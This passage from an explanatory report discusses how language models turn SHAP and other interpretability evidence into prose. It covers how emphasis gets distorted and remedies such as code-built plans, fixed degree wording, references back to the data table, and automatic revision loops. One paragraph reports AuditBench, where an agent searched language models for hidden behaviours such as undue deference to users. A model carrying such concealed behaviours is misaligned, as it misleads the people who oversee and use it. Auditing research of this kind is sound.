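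Human researchers also combine tools without a common scale, and their conclusions are often good. But they usually argue for the weight they give each result, and others can attack the argument. If an intervention contradicts an attention pattern, for example, a researcher can explain why the intervention is better evidence. A synthesis model could do this too if asked. If it only writes "above all", it states the conclusion of such an argument and leaves out the reasons.

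Another reply is that interventions provide the missing scale, because we can switch off whatever each tool points to and rank everything by how much the answer changes. This works for components, and in Arora and colleagues' results it separates the few groups that matter from the many that don't. But it can't rank a similarity score, which doesn't point to any particular component. It also underrates components that can stand in for each other, because switching off either one alone changes little.

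Giving an agent another tool can also change what it concludes from the evidence it already had. In *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), an agent tried to uncover hidden behaviours in language models. It found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 30.9% when it could also read summaries of test conversations held by another system. With the summaries, it was much better at spotting models that deferred too readily to users (41 of 64 runs instead of 17), but it recognised a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, down from 60. The summaries came mostly from scenarios about high-stakes sabotage, and they may have led the agent to spend less of its limited effort on questions that would have revealed the concern for animals.

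## Design choices that limit emphasis errors

A synthesis model can distort emphasis only where it has a choice, such as which items to mention, in what order and with which adjectives. A designer can use code to make some of these choices, settle others in the prompt and check the rest in the draft. Researchers have tested several such measures, though seldom with human readers. Others are only proposals based on how the errors arise.

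### Let code choose and order the items

Older programs for writing text from data usually worked in two stages. The first decided what to say and in what order, and the second put it into words. Moryossef, Goldberg and Dagan (2019), in *Step-by-Step*, brought this division back for neural networks. In their example, the facts are that John was born in London and that he works for IBM. A writer can start with either fact, put either name first within each fact ("IBM employs John" or "John works for IBM"), and use one sentence or two. These choices give 12 possible structures, each with a slightly different focus.

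In one data-to-text system, ordinary code first writes a plan that sets how the facts are divided into sentences and the order in which they appear. A neural translation model then turns the plan into English, one sentence at a time. Code can check the plan before any prose is written. According to a follow-up paper, *Improving Quality and Efficiency in Plan-based Neural Data-to-Text Generation* (2019), the planning stage guarantees that the plan contains all the facts in the input and no others.

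Moryossef and colleagues chose among possible plans by how closely they resembled the structure of human-written texts. For an explanation, code should instead order the items by evidence weight. Planning may also improve the prose. *Data-to-Text Generation with Content Selection and Planning* (2018) reports that a neural system with planning modules included more relevant facts in a better order, and its output was also more grammatical and concise.

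Those systems were far weaker than current language models, but newer evidence comes from public health. *EpiNarrate* (Datta, Venkatramanan and colleagues, 2026) generates summaries of COVID-19 projections, which cover different booster policies, virus variants, age groups and states. It first lists the comparisons that make sense. One rule allows a direct comparison of two scenarios only if they differ in exactly one respect, so that the summary can't attribute the effect of a milder variant to boosters. The system then selects facts from the list, and a fairly small language model, Gemma 4 26B, writes the summary.

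The table compares the results with those of GPT-5.5, which was given data and directly asked for a summary. Coverage is the share of findings in the experts' summary that also appear in the generated text, with half credit for partial mentions.

| Round of projections | Coverage, EpiNarrate | Coverage, GPT-5.5 | Correct numerical claims, EpiNarrate | Correct numerical claims, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
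| 17 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 100% of 26 | 100% of 15 |
| 18 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 89% of 34 | 88% of 28 |
| 19 | 0.78 | 0.35 | 100% of 30 | 100% of 13 |

GPT-5.5's numbers were as accurate as those from Datta and colleagues' system, but it left out more of what the experts considered important. When Datta and colleagues removed the structure that organises the scenarios from their own system, coverage fell from 0.78 to 0.28, while the numerical claims remained correct. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is weaker evidence because the full data would not fit in a prompt, so GPT-5.5 received only a random sample. The evaluation also used only three summaries, and a language model judged the coverage. A SHAP table with four rows fits in any prompt, so a plan would help mostly by ordering and grouping the evidence.

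Code that selects items also needs a suitable criterion. In a separate analysis, Datta and colleagues ranked each state's figures by how surprising they were, given the totals for its region and for that type of figure. Experts generally gave high ratings to surprising age patterns, such as the large share of projected deaths among older people in Alaska, but lower ratings to some surprising hospital figures. In explaining a loan decision, a similar mistake would be to select the inputs on which the applicant is most unusual when the reader wants to know which inputs most affected the decision.

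Code that shortens a table should report what it removed. Suppose a larger credit model has 20 inputs and the narrative covers four. The other 16 might raise the risk by 0.15 in total and lower it by 0.14. If *K* is the set of inputs that the narrative keeps, code can calculate two remainders:

$$r_{net} = \sum_{i \notin K} \phi_i \qquad\qquad r_{gross} = \sum_{i \notin K} |\phi_i|$$

Here the net remainder is 0.01 and the gross remainder is 0.29, so a writer who sees both can say that the other inputs mattered but largely cancelled out. A writer who sees only the net remainder might say that the other inputs hardly mattered.

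Two more rules would help with counterevidence. Code could always keep the strongest item on each side, because the four largest contributions may all count against the applicant. It could also recognise unusual cases, such as the Portuguese students who had to take remedial classes although all three main inputs were in their favour. The plan could then give the real reason, that the school requires classes once the risk reaches just 10%. These rules are untested but simple to program.

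### Explain rank and direction in the prompt

If a language model still chooses the order, detailed instructions help a lot. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues had each of four models write 60 narratives with a detailed prompt and 60 with a brief one. Both prompts included all the necessary data, but only the detailed one included instructions to make each input's rank and sign clear. The table shows the range across the four models.

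| Measure | Detailed prompt | Brief prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Rank accuracy | 0.82–0.93 | 0.64–0.80 |
| Sign accuracy | 0.96–0.99 | 0.77–0.92 |
| Value accuracy | 0.96–0.99 | 0.94–0.97 |

Rank accuracy was 13 to 19 points higher with the detailed prompt for every model. That prompt also explained SHAP and the task at greater length, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the rule about rank and sign.

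Instructions don't eliminate rank errors. The best model Van den Bulck and colleagues tested still got about 8% of ranks wrong with a detailed prompt. In 82% of the rank mistakes across their five models, the model listed the right three inputs in the wrong order. Code could prevent most of these by assigning each input a position in a plan and rejecting drafts that depart from it.

An explanation needs to describe every effect in relation to the same outcome. When a model predicts one of two outcomes, a contribution towards one counts against the other, so "a positive effect" could mean either. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues supplied SHAP values for one outcome only and told the synthesis model to describe every effect in relation to it. For a loan, the simplest solution is to say whether each input raised or lowered the risk of default and to avoid the word "positive".

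Another misreading is to treat the sign of a SHAP value as the effect of increasing the input. *Generative Explainability for Next-Generation Networks* (Rezaei, Ayoub and colleagues, 2026) includes a language model's explanation of a predicted error rate on an optical network connection. The number of spans (sections of fibre) had a negative SHAP value, and the model wrote that more spans reduce errors. But this connection had only six spans, and that low number reduced the prediction. With a more detailed prompt, the same model explained the value correctly.

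That prompt also included SHAP interaction values, which measure how far the joint effect of two inputs differs from the sum of their separate effects. Unlike ordinary SHAP values, these could support a sentence like "the savings are small, so the long loan is risky".

To test the prompt, two experts rated 40 explanations from each version without knowing which version each came from. For correct explanations, they also judged whether the text highlighted the most critical aspects of the evidence. Few studies ask people to judge emphasis this directly.

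| Rating | Plain prompt with SHAP values | Structured prompt with interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 96.3% | 97.5% |
| Highlights the most critical aspects | 88.8% | 95.0% |
| Usefulness (0 to 5) | 3.77 | 4.38 |

The improvement in emphasis amounts to about five of the 80 ratings. It may not come from the interaction values, because the new prompt also included an instruction to pick out the two or three most important inputs. The language model used the interactions only when an input seemed to reduce errors in a way that contradicted expert expectations, and it then had to revise its conclusion to account for them. This gives the model a legitimate way to explain a surprising entry, but it could also encourage the model to explain away an entry that it should report.

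### Give words of degree a fixed meaning

A model can follow the right order and still call everything "major", as narrative C does. Code can prevent this by choosing the words of degree. The following scheme is a proposal with arbitrary limits, but a bank could publish those limits and apply them to everyone.

| Share of total weight | Wording |
|---|---|
| More than 50% | the dominant factor |
| 25% to 50% | a major factor |
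| 10% to under 25% | a smaller factor |
| Less than 10% | a minor factor |

Each band needs both an upper and a lower limit. ELIA's checker had only minimum scores, so it could have accepted "critical" for the weaker of two nearly equal items. Shares should be calculated from all the inputs, including those that code has cut. If code cut savings from the invented applicant's table and the shares were calculated from what remained, loan length would appear to have 65% of the weight instead of its actual 57%.

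Fixed limits can give different words to near-ties, as they would for inputs at 24% and 26%. To avoid this, code can group the inputs before assigning wording. It starts with the largest input and adds every other input with at least two-thirds of its weight, then repeats this with the inputs that remain. Each group gets the wording of its largest member. For the invented applicant, loan length forms a group of its own. The account balance, at 0.07, forms the next group with credit history and savings, which are both above two-thirds of that weight (about 0.047).

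Grouping ignores the sign, so it can also show when two opposing factors have similar strength. In Cedro and Martens' loan narrative, for example, the credit amount and the applicant's age would have formed one group and received the same wording.

An input's share of the weight doesn't show how much the prediction moved in total. An input could have 57% of the weight when the risk rose from 30% to 31%, and calling it "dominant" would make a trivial change sound important. The narrative should therefore state both the starting value and the final prediction.

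Ordinal phrases are another option. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, the football narrative first relied on "slightly" and "minor", which left the ranking unclear. The revised version made the ranking clear by calling the inputs "the second most impactful factor", "the third most important feature" and "the fourth factor". But ordinals convey only the order. For the invented applicant, "first, second, third and fourth" would suggest a steady decline, even though the first item is more than three times as large as the second and the others are almost tied.

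Bands would keep this information if readers understand the words as intended. To check this, the designer could ask readers to divide 100 points among the inputs, then adjust the wording based on their answers.

### Keep general knowledge separate from the evidence

A remark such as "a lot can go wrong over so many years" helps a reader understand why the loan's length might matter, but the SHAP table doesn't support it. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues record such assumptions separately when they evaluate a narrative. A designer could show readers this separation by putting general knowledge in its own sentence under a fixed label, such as "General background". Readers could then see that the remark is a plausible reason and not a finding about the credit model.

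The prompt should also make these reasons optional. If the model can write "the evidence does not show why," it should be less likely to reverse the sign of a surprising entry. In medicine or law, experts could also supply approved background statements for the model to choose from. Neither the label nor the optional reasons have been tested comparatively on SHAP narratives.

Some errors arise because the prompt contains facts that the model being explained never used. Van den Bulck and colleagues found that withholding attributes such as race and health removed most of the differences in coverage and tone caused by these labels, but not the sign errors that came from other inputs. However, GPT-4o-mini misreported the outside job offers of Saudi employees in 20 of 38 cases when the prompt left out the protected attributes, compared with 6 when it included them. There is no obvious reason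 for this, so a designer should test both versions. In medicine, an explanation may also need the patient's age or sex to make sense.

The same idea could apply to the rest of the profile. The narrative about the 48-month German loan included the size of the loan, although the prompt contained no SHAP value for it. A prompt that listed only the inputs in the plan would prevent this, but it would also rule out advice the applicant might have found useful.

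### Link the text to the table

*Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) has the language model write the name of a data field wherever a value should appear. In a summary of a basketball game, for example, the model writes a reference to "visitor.city", and code replaces it with "Portland". Readers can hover over the word to see where it came from. The references pointed to the right field more than 99% of the time. When references were instead added afterwards by searching the text for matching values, at most 46% were right, because many players have the same number of points or rebounds.

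The researchers then asked 60 people to check summaries, some of which contained a wrong number. With the references, people took 20% less time on average and found the task 14% easier. But they were no better at finding the errors, and they felt 5% more confident in their answers. References therefore save time, but they can give readers some of the same false reassurance as fluent prose.

There is little sign that references stop a model from replacing a supplied fact with one it remembers. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues tested this with obituaries of famous scientists, some with altered life stories. A language model answered questions about each obituary and was right 72% of the time for texts with references and 69% for ordinary ones. When the prompt included two examples, it was right 79% of the time for both. The models in this test were old.

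A reference covers only a value, which is its main limitation for emphasis. The researchers point out that the words around it can still be wrong. "Above all, the applicant's small savings raised the risk" could link correctly to the savings row even if savings were a minor factor. One solution is to treat words of degree as references too. The table would have a column for the wording that code has assigned to each input, and the model would refer to that column as it does to a number. The model could then control where "the dominant factor" appears, but not which input it describes.

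Printing the table next to the text also makes sense. For most people it should be simpler than a SHAP plot, perhaps four labelled bars in order of size, each marked "raised the risk" or "lowered the risk". Someone who misreads the prose can then see that one bar is far longer than the rest. It is unclear how often people would look at the table.

### Check the draft and revise it

He and Martens built a system that looks for errors in a finished narrative and sends it back for revision. It has up to four parts:

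- The narrator is a language model that writes and revises the text.
- The evaluator extracts the ranks, signs and values from the text, and code compares them with the SHAP table. It reports which input has which kind of error, but not the correct answer.
- The critic looks up the correct answer and gives specific instructions, for example to move a sentence. One version consists only of code, and in the other a language model summarises the instructions.
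- The coherence agent is a language model that suggests changes to improve the flow.

The experiment started with 100 narratives from an older DeepSeek model, the worst of four sets, to leave more room for improvement. The table shows the results with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every language-model role and up to two revisions of each text. A narrative counts as faulty if the evaluator finds any error in a rank, sign or value. In each case, 30 narratives were faulty at the start.

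| Parts added to the narrator and evaluator | Faulty narratives at the end | Final rank accuracy | Faulty at the end, with voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0.990 | 1 |
| Critic with a language model | 9 | 0.960 | 6 |
| Critic in code | 8 | 0.960 | 6 |
| Critic with a language model, coherence agent | 28 | 0.860 | 23 |
| Critic in code, coherence agent | 25 | 0.878 | 20 |

The simplest design reduced the number of faulty narratives by 90%, partly because its vague feedback left Claude free to rewrite unclear phrases, while the critic told it only to move sentences. In the narrative that introduced the least important input with "most critically", the sentences were already in the right order. The critic asked for a reordering anyway, and Claude changed nothing. After reading the remaining faulty texts, He and Martens concluded that the three designs without a coherence agent were about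 equally good, because many of the reported errors were misreadings by the evaluator.

Weaker models need more guidance. With DeepSeek-V3.2, 14 narratives were still faulty under the simplest design, compared with 5 under the design with the language-model critic. With Mistral Medium 3.1, the counts were 21 and 8, respectively.

#### When better flow makes the ranking worse

Adding the coherence agent reversed nearly all of this progress. With the code-based critic, rank accuracy fell on four of the five datasets. With the language-model critic, it fell on three and stayed the same on one. Results for other language models were mixed when the coherence agent was used with the language-model critic. Mistral's rank accuracy dropped from 0.897 to 0.748, while DeepSeek's remained at 0.922.

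For example, one loan narrative discussed a favourable input, then an unfavourable one, then another favourable one, in order of weight. The agent suggested moving the unfavourable input to the end because it interrupted "the flow of positive factors". That would put counterevidence below a less important item, although the same advice would be sensible for an essay.

The agent's suggestions may have caused the decline, but the extra revisions may have too. Without a coherence agent, the system stopped as soon as a narrative had no errors. Adding the agent sent every narrative through both revisions, including the 70 that had been fine at the start, which created more opportunities to damage a good text. Some of the agent's suggestions also improved emphasis. For example, it suggested deleting "slightly" from a sentence about the most influential input, where the word contradicted the input's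 importance in a way that a check of ranks would miss.

In the existing system, the coherence agent evaluated the narrative without access to the SHAP table, so it had no information about which parts of the order mattered. One proposal, which might work better, is to give the agent the plan and let it change only transitions and sentence structure. Another is to check the ranks again after the last edit for flow.

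#### More readers, more inputs and more rounds

To reduce misreadings, He and Martens had five language models extract the information separately and used the majority's answer for each rank, sign and value. This helped four of the five models, as the last column of the table shows for Claude. DeepSeek-V3.2 was already the most accurate at extracting information from difficult texts, and adding the less accurate models' answers made its results worse. With the language-model critic, its faulty narratives rose from 5 to 9. In Claude's runs, the majority was still wrong about 18 narratives, 13 of which DeepSeek had read correctly, so one accurate model may work better than a majority vote.

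Longer narratives were harder to get right. The next table shows rank accuracy for narratives about four and eight inputs, before and after revision with the code-based critic.

| Model | Four inputs | Eight inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.905 → 0.960 | 0.750 → 0.939 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.912 → 0.978 | 0.783 → 0.968 |
| GPT-5 | 0.885 → 0.968 | 0.740 → 0.829 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.907 → 0.980 | 0.729 → 0.808 |
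| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.847 → 0.930 | 0.656 → 0.804 |

All five models started from the same eight-input narratives, so their starting scores, which ranged from 0.656 to 0.783, differ because of how each model read them. If language models differ this much on which of eight inputs a text presents as more important, human readers may well be unsure too, which is a good reason to keep the number of inputs small or to group them.

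When the system could revise up to nine times, most of the improvement came in the first two revisions, though Llama improved more slowly. At the end, 27 narratives across the five models were still marked as faulty. The researchers attributed 23 of these to misreadings by the evaluator and 4 to confusing instructions from the critic. The quality of the first draft mattered more than extra revisions. GPT-5 reached a rank accuracy of 0.960 starting from the best set of drafts and 0.865 starting from the worst.

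All these results share a weakness in that the system corrects a text until it passes the system's own evaluation. Without voting, Claude both wrote and read the narratives, so a result of 3 faulty narratives in 100 means that Claude could recover the right answers from the other 97. The loop also checks only one aspect of emphasis, order, so it would accept narrative C, whose ranks, signs and values are all correct.

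Another check tests whether the narratives depend on the evidence at all. *DISSOLVR* (2026) uses a language model to explain its predictions of how well a chemical dissolves. Its developers replaced the trained predictor with an untrained one, which gives meaningless evidence, and kept the prompt the same. The two sets of explanations agreed very little, so the language model was not just repeating general chemistry. The developers conclude that the explanations are "strictly faithful", but this claim is too strong, because a narrative can respond to its evidence and still get the order of the inputs wrong. A more demanding test would swap the weights of two inputs and check whether their places in the narrative change too.

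### The loan refusal, rewritten

Under these rules, code would first turn the invented applicant's table into a plan. The percentages are shares of the total weight.

| Sentence | Content | Wording set by code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicted risk of 60%, loan refused | – |
| 2 | Starting value of 30% | – |
| 3 | Loan length (57%), raised the risk | "the dominant factor" |
| 4 | Account balance (17%), credit history (14%) and savings (12%) form one group | "smaller factors of similar size" |
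| 5 | Balance and savings raised the risk, credit history lowered it | – |
| 6 | No inputs left out | – |
| 7 | One general remark about loan length | "General background" |
| 8 | What the evidence doesn't show | – |

The synthesis model then writes the sentences:

> The model put the risk of default at 60%, and the bank refused the loan. Without any information about the applicant, the model would have expected a risk of 30%. The length of the loan raised the risk and counted for more than the other three factors together. Those three were similar in size. A low account balance and small savings raised the risk, while a record with no missed payments lowered it. The model used no other information about the applicant. As general background, a longer loan leaves more time for a borrower's circumstances to change. The evidence does not show whether this is why the length counted, or whether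 the bank would have approved a shorter loan.

This text puts the main reason first and mentions the clean repayment record, while narrative B does neither. It also shows how much more loan length contributed than the other factors, which C does not. It improves on A too, because A says that the balance raised the risk "a little" and the savings raised it "slightly". A reader might look for a difference between these words, although the two contributions are close.

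A standard check would still penalize the new text. The text mentions savings before credit history, the reverse of their order in the table, so an extraction model that infers rank from position would give it a rank accuracy of 0.50. A revision loop would then try to correct an order that misleads nobody. The checker should be given the groups as well as the ranks, and it should accept any order within a group.

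### The price in readability, and when to use a template

Even without the background, the rewritten explanation is rather dry and 88 words long, compared with 51 for narrative A. The next table lists each measure's drawbacks for readers and how good the evidence is that the measure works.

| Measure | Evidence | Cost to the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Code chooses and orders the items | Tested on other kinds of data | Related inputs may end up far apart |
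| A sentence on what the table leaves out | Proposal | A longer text |
| Detailed rules on rank and sign | Tested with four models | Almost none |
| Fixed words of degree | Proposal | Repetitive wording |
| Labelled background | Proposal | Reasons stand apart from the inputs they explain |
| Withholding unused attributes | Tested, with mixed results | A less personal text |
| Links to the table | Tested for checking numbers, not emphasis | Little on a screen, but no use in a printed letter |
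| Automatic revision | Tested with language models as readers | Stiff phrases such as "the fourth factor" |

A plan and fixed wording leave the synthesis model so few choices that a template could produce nearly the same text. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues note that careful templates can guarantee that they add nothing false, but that they take a lot of work, suit only one subject and may sound robotic. Laypeople who compared the two on credit and diabetes predictions found a language model's answers much more useful than a template's, even though some of the model's answers were less accurate.

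The amount of work depends on the task. A credit model with 20 inputs, two directions and four degrees needs 160 phrases, plus some rules for joining them. A language model could draft these once, and a person could check them all before the bank sends its first letter. For a bank that sends thousands of refusals based on the same model, this is probably better than having a language model write each letter, because the bank would know in advance every sentence an applicant might receive.

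Templates are less practical when the inputs change from case to case, when the evidence includes free text, or when readers ask follow-up questions. A language model can handle these situations, but the checks matter more as it is given more freedom.

The table alone is often better for specialists. A data scientist who audits a credit model needs the exact contributions, including the small ones, and prose would only slow the work down. The table is also safer when the evidence comes from several tools without a common scale, because prose would have to put their findings in an order that the evidence doesn't support. Most applicants can't use a SHAP table by itself, but the person who helps them appeal may need one, so the bank should provide it with the letter.
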